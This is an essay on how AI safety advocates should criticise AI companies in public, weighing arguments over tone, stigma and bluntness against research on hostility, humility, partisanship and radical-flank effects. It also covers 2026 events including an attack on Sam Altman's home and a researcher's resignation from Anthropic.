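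The angriest objection was that some people are enemies. One reader wrote that no compromise is possible with those who insist on building something that will probably destroy humanity. Another argued that advocates who can't bring themselves to call such people the enemy won't convince anyone that they are as worried as they claim.

Someone answered that critics can condemn people's actions without judging their character. People who are called murderers may stop listening, or decide that they might as well act like murderers. Colleagues who might have changed their minds may give up on them too. The angry reader replied that the aim wasn't to persuade AI researchers, because companies would replace anyone who quit, so somebody outside had to stop the companies. But a campaign to stop companies by law needs voters and officials to believe that the work is dangerous, which doesn't require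 judging anyone's character either.

Critch expected people to accuse him of tone policing, meaning objecting to how something is said instead of answering what is said. He argues that real policing involves a threat, whereas he only wants people to say things like "I don't think it's helpful", which he suggests calling "tone moderating". This addresses the word "policing" better than the complaint that talk about tone crowds out talk about substance. A better defence is to answer the claim first and mention the tone afterwards. Critch did roughly that with Yudkowsky when he first said he didn't believe the prediction and then objected to its effects.

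### Stay in your lane?

*Your hot takes are killing your credibility* makes a more tactical argument for restraint. Its author, a former physicist, works for ControlAI, a group campaigning for an international ban on superintelligent AI. The author divides public figures into influencers, whose audiences care who they are, and professionals, whose audiences care what they know. The author argues that safety researchers are professionals and should talk only about AI risk.

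The post's example is a political scandal over an imaginary Alpine Worm. A researcher who posts an anti-worm opinion won't change many minds about worms but will lose pro-worm followers. When the researcher meets a pro-worm politician, the AI industry can bring up the anti-worm post. The author's rule of thumb is "Don't make arguments others can't repeat."

Several readers thought this advice was outdated. They said influencers now sway elections and policy, while the public distrusts experts who stick to their expertise. One added that audiences are very good at guessing an expert's politics, so keeping quiet about them can look like concealment. It might be better to give the evidence, then state one's values openly and separately. Another blamed the distrust on experts who hadn't stuck to their expertise, such as doctors who made exceptions to Covid rules for protests they agreed with.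 In support of the advice, a reader noted that more than 100 British politicians had signed ControlAI's statement on extinction risk.

The advice restricts what researchers discuss more than the tone they use, which makes it easier to defend. A researcher can follow it fully and still call a company's safety plan terrible. It helps less when politicians choose the subject. One reader observed that Hegseth had just named effective altruism as an enemy. The author replied that the post was written for individuals, not for a movement, and that the attack on Anthropic was a symptom of experts straying into partisan politics. But Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was about how the military could use its models, a subject well within an AI company's expertise.

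### The case for sharpness

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks many advocates are too timid. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that if advocates act as if it's embarrassing to believe that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as embarrassing. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a bigger worry, that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

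His other example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid. He argued that politicians get suspicious when people who say everyone might die ask only for annual reports, and he noted that leading Republicans had talked about AI regulation as something that would protect big companies or help China. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

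His better evidence is the endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. His friend also cautioned that even if courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023. Still, the endorsements show that some serious people will publicly endorse a very blunt message.

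They don't show that insults work, and Soares doesn't say so. His footnote explains that "cowardice" refers to the content of what people say, "not the tone or demeanor", and he accepts that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. So Soares and Critch conflict less than their titles suggest. A researcher could satisfy Soares completely by saying "I think this company's work may kill everyone, and it should stop", without mentioning hatred.

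Geoffrey Miller, whose posts on X Habryka had criticised, went further in a long reply to Soares. He called for "the courage to morally stigmatize" the people who lead, fund and work for the AI industry. Miller argued that people judge other people and don't get angry at abstract forces. He said people wouldn't believe parents who said that someone was endangering their children but wouldn't denounce that person. He wanted advocates to call the industry's staff evil and ostracise them, then offer them redemption if they quit and blew the whistle.

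One reader accepted nearly all of this but objected to condemning people as well as their work. The reader wrote that "The work you're doing is evil" was fine, but "You're a creep / evil / bad person" was not, because it closes off communication and gradual change. Another feared being wrong, since it is hard to take back calling someone evil. Miller answered that safety advocates had tried open communication and mutual respect for a decade while companies kept speeding up.

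An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people Miller wanted to stigmatise, then joined the thread. By then it had turned to Adolf Eichmann, and the researcher found the comparison abhorrent and said it gave them no wish to talk to the people making it. This is good evidence of how one insider reacts, but weaker evidence against Miller's plan, which could also work by putting off people who haven't joined yet. But Miller's decade of failed politeness doesn't show that stigma would succeed, and most of the stigma he wants could attach to the job rather than to the people doing it, since calling the work evil would put off plenty of recruits.

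Another argument for sharp criticism is that AI companies get too little of it from the people best placed to give it. A LessWrong contributor called such criticism "an under-incentivized public good", meaning that everyone benefits from it but the critic suffers for it. Many people who enter AI safety hope to work for one of the big companies some day and expect that a reputation as a critic would rule this out. Much of the field's money came from the companies or from a funder that the contributor thought sympathetic to them. The contributor found it easier to criticise the companies after spending time in London and Washington, away from the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of their staff live.

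Replying to Soares, a researcher at Google DeepMind guessed that an employee who kept calling the race to superintelligence insane on podcasts would probably lose permission to give interviews. The researcher considered this normal for a large company and worth accepting for the influence the job brings. Soares thought such a rule would mislead the public, because people who hear only calm safety researchers will assume things are under control.

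This seems to contradict Critch, who thought OpenAI was getting too much criticism, but both could be right. Strangers can attack a famous company without risk, while people who understand its safety work may risk their careers by criticizing it. In that case, what's missing is informed criticism, which more dunks won't provide. Someone who had built a project to rate the companies' safety practices made a similar point to the contributor, saying that the useful thing is accurate evaluation, including of what companies do well.

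### Courteous enemies, and leaving X

Gabriel Alfour wants people to recognize their enemies but stay "cordial, polite and professional" with them, a position that doesn't fit either side. In *How to think about enemies* he argues that many nice, smart people refuse almost on principle to see anyone as an enemy, and "consistently get screwed over" as a result. His main example is Greenpeace, but in the comments he applied the idea to OpenAI. LessWrong members had recommended working there for the sake of safety, and some of that safety research helped to produce ChatGPT. Alfour wrote that if they had thought of OpenAI as an enemy, they would have expected it to use whatever they gave it.

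Readers objected that Alfour hadn't proved his case against Greenpeace, and that anyone who attacks an organisation should cite evidence. Alfour called this a selective demand for rigour. He argued that if only negative claims need sources, people will publish praise freely and keep their doubts to themselves, and the community will think too well of everyone. He is right about the asymmetry, but asking for sources for praise too would fix it. One critic told him that the post could have been twice as harsh without earning a downvote if he had substantiated its claims.

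The last piece of advice is to stay off X altogether. One LessWrong member argued that its users fall into a fast loop of seeking approval, until their thoughts become like posts: "short, vague, lacking in context, status-driven, reactive". This is especially harmful to alignment researchers, because they need to think clearly about hard problems. When asked about writing elsewhere and using X only to share finished work, the member agreed that this was less bad, since it avoids the rapid back-and-forth. Another reader thought that researchers could stay if they wrote at length and remained reasonable while their opponents were nasty, because "that's how you actually win".

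## Has researchers' conduct cost their cause credibility?

The advice to stay reasonable because "that's how you actually win" is a prediction, and psychologists and economists have tested parts of it. A rude post by Ana could make readers trust her less, make them less willing to support the AI rules she wants, or give her opponents something to use against other safety researchers, including polite ones. One effect can occur without the others, since a reader can find Ana obnoxious and still think she's right about the model.

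Experiments can measure trust and support. What opponents said after two events in 2026 is better evidence of whether researchers' conduct gave them arguments to use against the researchers' cause. None of the experiments below used a speaker who warns about AI. Their subjects include vaccines, modified food, teaching software and animal rights, so applying the results to AI takes some guesswork.

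### Trust in the speaker

König and Jucks (2019), in *Hot topics in science communication*, showed people a scientific debate online and varied whether one speaker used neutral or aggressive language and whether the introduction called him a scientist or a lobbyist. When he was aggressive, viewers trusted him less, found his information less credible and felt they had learned less. They also trusted him less when he was introduced as a lobbyist, but they found his information just as credible.

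Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues (2021), in *Keep Calm in Heated Debates*, used a much milder manipulation. They gave 222 trainee teachers in Germany one of two versions of a newspaper article about two experts arguing over a vocabulary program. Both versions contained the same arguments, but in one the reporter's verbs and adverbs made the experts sound angry, for example by changing "Völkel replied" to "Völkel retorted aggressively". The researchers measured the difference between the two groups in standard deviations (d), where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

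Readers of the angry version rated the experts lower on integrity (d = 0.65) and benevolence, or concern for others (d = 0.76). Ratings of expertise fell much less (d = 0.27). Readers were also far more inclined to attribute the disagreement to a personal conflict. A similar loss of trust would hurt safety researchers, whose opponents already accuse them of inventing dangers for money or power. However, the trainees rated both experts together, so the study can't show what happens when one side gets angry and the other stays calm.

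Dunks also tend to sound very confident, so research on humility is relevant. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,034 participants. In one, 317 people read about Susan Moore, an invented scientist looking for treatments for long COVID. Some read a colleague's remark that Moore was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something", others read that she was "not afraid to assert what she knows", and a control group read neither.

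Trust in Moore averaged 6.43 when she seemed humble, 6.17 in the control group and 5.62 when she didn't seem humble. The increase over the control group was small enough to be chance, but the decrease was clear. Belief in her research also fell, from an average of 5.00 in the control group to 4.45 among people who read the version in which she didn't seem humble.

This is awkward for blunt speakers as well as rude ones. "Not afraid to assert what she knows" could describe the kind of advocate Soares wants, or Ana telling Carl that she ran the model 400 times. But the descriptions of Moore also changed how respectful she seemed of other people's views, so confidence alone may not explain the drop.

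Scientists can also lose credibility by expressing partisan political views. In *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024), 1,700 Americans rated invented profiles of academics that used real tweets to convey political leanings. Respondents found strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. Moderate Republicans were rated 9% less credible and moderate Democrats 7%. People were also less willing to read what the partisan scientists wrote. The main results held up in a repeat of the experiment with another 2,000 people.

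Much of the penalty came from supporters of the other party. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic scientists about equally, while Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican ones. The experiment supports the advice to avoid topics like the imaginary Alpine Worm, at least for researchers who need both parties to listen. It is weaker evidence about dunking, because it varied the posts' political opinions but not their politeness. Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a bigger penalty than the experiment showed. People who warn their colleagues about credibility may also be overestimating the danger.

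Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *Political expression of academics on Twitter*, studied 99,274 academics from 2016 to 2022, using Google software that estimates the probability that a tweet is toxic. Tweets by politically active American academics averaged 0.049, compared with 0.085 for American users in general. Toxicity among academics fell slightly over the period, although they talked about themselves more.

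They also compared academics who had a large Twitter following but modest academic standing with those who had high standing but a small following. The research on feeds suggests that the platform may reward put-downs, but the popular academics were slightly less toxic (0.043 against 0.047). The data cover every field and end in December 2022, before most of the quarrels over AI, so safety researchers may be different.

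A field's reputation may depend on very few of its members. In Garg and Fetzer's data, the top 5% of accounts had 40% of the followers, and the number of likes academics received was almost unrelated to how often other scholars cited them. Outsiders could easily get their idea of AI safety from a handful of people who aren't its leading researchers. Hundreds of courteous researchers with small followings would do little to change that impression.

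### Support for the cause

People can lose trust in a speaker without changing their minds about what the speaker is arguing for. The trainee teachers thought worse of the angry experts, but their opinion of the vocabulary program hardly changed (d = 0.04). This may be because the program was made up and nobody had strong feelings about it.

Vaccination is a harder test. In *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, Schmid and Werner (2023) ran four experiments with 3,226 Americans, three on vaccination against an invented disease and one on genetically modified food. Participants read an exchange on a fictional social network in which one person spread misinformation and, in most versions, a defender of the science answered. The hostile versions added swear words, direct insults and capital letters. Before and after the exchange, the researchers asked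 participants about their attitudes and intentions, such as whether they would get the vaccine.

In Schmid and Werner's first experiment, with 521 people, a hostile rebuttal worked slightly less well than a neutral one, by about 0.2 standard deviations for both attitudes and intentions. A larger experiment with 1,200 people found differences of 0.09 and 0.06, small enough to be due to chance. Schmid and Werner had also expected hostility to backfire by violating readers' expectations, particularly when the person being rebutted had been polite, but they found no good evidence of that.

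The larger experiment also included a group who saw the misinformation with no reply. Compared with that group, a neutral rebuttal improved attitudes to vaccination by 0.41 standard deviations, and a hostile one with swearing improved them by 0.32. The hostile rebuttal kept most of the benefit even though hostility consistently made messages seem less competent. Hostility didn't help the people spreading misinformation either, and in that experiment their hostile posts were slightly less persuasive than their neutral ones.

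The hostile rebuttals contained the same counterarguments as the neutral ones, with abuse added, so the results don't justify dunks that offer no counterargument. Ana's blunt reply to Carl would still work if she swore in it, because it would still point readers to the page with her results. Her joke about giving the next report pictures contains no evidence, so it's closer to an insult without a rebuttal, which the experiments didn't test.

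The vaccine result may also not apply to arguments about AI risk. Someone defending vaccines can draw on a scientific consensus, and readers may have heard the case elsewhere. The argument that AI could kill everyone is less familiar and experts disagree about it, so readers probably rely more on whether the speaker seems trustworthy. A loss of trust can spread to the message, though it barely did for vaccines. König and Jucks found that aggression made the information itself less credible, and Moore's apparent lack of humility lowered belief in her research.

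One advocate's behaviour might also change how the public sees others in the same cause. Social scientists use the term "radical flank effect" for how a movement's most extreme members affect support for its moderates. Extremists could make the whole movement look unreasonable, or make the moderates look sensible by comparison.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group whose members either marched peacefully or used radical tactics, such as blocking traffic, dousing meat trucks with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocating violence. The group's aims also varied, from improving conditions on farms to ending all human use of animal products. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate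 group.

Average support for the moderate group was 5.01 after people read about peaceful tactics and 5.25 after they read about radical ones. In a second experiment, on the climate movement, support rose similarly, from 69.31 to 73.15 on a different scale. Both gains are real but small, at about 0.14 standard deviations.

The radical animal rights group's tactics reduced its own support from 3.94 to 2.99, and its aims reduced it more, from 4.46 to 2.53. The radical aims had no clear effect on support for the moderates. If AI is similar, a group demanding a total halt might lose a lot of support without helping or hurting a group that wants safety tests. But giving up meat is a bigger sacrifice for most people than giving up a future AI model, so the demand for a halt may be less unpopular.

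According to Simpson and colleagues, earlier studies of extreme protest found that violence and property destruction, which differ from rude posts, usually reduce support for the activists who use them and can reduce support for what they want. Studies of how radicals affect moderates outside the laboratory have given mixed results, partly because a group may turn radical in response to a rival's success. Simpson and colleagues also warn that their design may favour the moderates, because people compared two groups they had just read about. Someone on X might see an insult one week and a moderate proposal the next, and remember only that both came from "the AI safety people".

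Simpson and colleagues point out that a movement's opponents may deliberately link its moderates to its radicals, which could cancel the benefit or reverse it.

### Ammunition for opponents

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. A few days earlier the New Yorker had published an article in which many anonymous sources described Altman as deceptive. Altman called the article "incendiary" in a blog post and wondered whether the attack showed "the power of words and narratives".

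Others blamed people who warn about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read Discord posts by the accused man and saw "a long radicalization process shaped by 'AI existential risk' rhetoric". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, blamed the "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" held by "the Doomers". Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, called the attack "the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies'", slightly misquoting the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

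In *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, Wright (2026) replied that writers aren't morally responsible for violence they neither endorsed nor meant to encourage. He thought it was fair to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more likely, but argued that anyone asking should also look at Silicon Valley, where rich people with a stake in AI work openly to prevent its regulation. His examples included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had given $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes candidates who favour regulating AI. Wright thought the belief that such people had blocked the normal political routes could have driven the attacker as much as anything Yudkowsky wrote.

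Wright was guessing about the attacker's motives, and so were the people he was answering. His reply shows that they weakened their case by choosing one influence and ignoring others, but it doesn't show that warnings of extinction played no part. Someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone has an obvious, terrible reason to consider violence, however politely the warning was phrased.

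None of the accusations Wright reports was about a safety researcher being rude. Lehane objected to a view of the world, Weiss-Blatt to talk of existential risk, and Krishnan to a book title. Altman came closest to complaining about personal attacks, but his complaint was about a magazine. Krishnan's post shows a drawback of bluntness, since a title like "Everyone Dies" is much easier to turn against its writers than a cautious one. But the title also helped make the argument hard to ignore, which was Soares's reason for speaking bluntly.

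The second event began on September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X that were severe but not insulting. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He called the race a "hubristic gamble" and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

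Coxon named no individuals. His most personal charge was that many executives and senior researchers chose calm words for the press while expressing fear in private. He also described Anthropic's reasoning in terms its staff might accept, saying that they understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build the technology themselves.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered publicly that "Jacob is correct here". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Hubinger seems unlikely to have written this under a thread that called Anthropic's staff evil. The OpenAI researcher who faced the Eichmann comparison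 lost any wish to talk. These are only two people, but they responded very differently to harsh criticism of their employers.

Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that the thread had 173 million views by September 25. Johnston also cites Blue Rose Research polling which suggested that AI's prominence in the public's mind had grown more in one week than in the previous year. Most people can't repeat this success, since it depended on resigning from Anthropic, but it shows that a post can reach a huge audience without humiliating anyone.

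It didn't protect safety advocates from attack either. Johnston describes a backlash in which accounts called them doomers and woke, linked them to effective altruism and looked for other weak points in their reputations. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and around the same time President Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

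To find out who was behind this, Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism was a "doomer cult", that AI safety was tied to the "woke left", and that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary, as well as criticism of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. All nine rose sharply after Coxon resigned, though Johnston also attributes some of the increase to an essay by Dario Amodei about pacing AI development.

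Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups, including Leading the Future and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He campaigns for AI companies to be more accountable, and he chose both the keywords and the accounts, so his figures are a poor guide to how common these attacks were on X as a whole. The timing doesn't prove coordination, since a thread with 173 million views would draw many replies without any organiser. Johnston also lists heavy posters with no known industry ties, including some on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype, and he accepts that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism.

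Johnston's analysis is more useful as a record of what opponents chose to say. The attacks he describes are mostly about beliefs, funding and political ties, much like the earlier attacks on Anthropic by Sacks and Hegseth. He doesn't report opponents circulating rude posts by safety researchers, but he was searching for other accusations and could easily have missed them. Opponents looking for weak points would also have welcomed an old insult. Rude posts may therefore have played some part, but nothing in his account suggests that the backlash needed them.

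The "woke left" label could be more damaging than any of those insults. In the experiment by Alabrese and colleagues, Republicans lost confidence in scientists who seemed to be Democrats, so if Republicans come to see AI safety as a left-wing cause, researchers might lose credibility even without discussing party politics. Some researchers make the label easier to apply by posting about politics, but that line of attack also became more common after Coxon's thread, which didn't mention a party or a politician.
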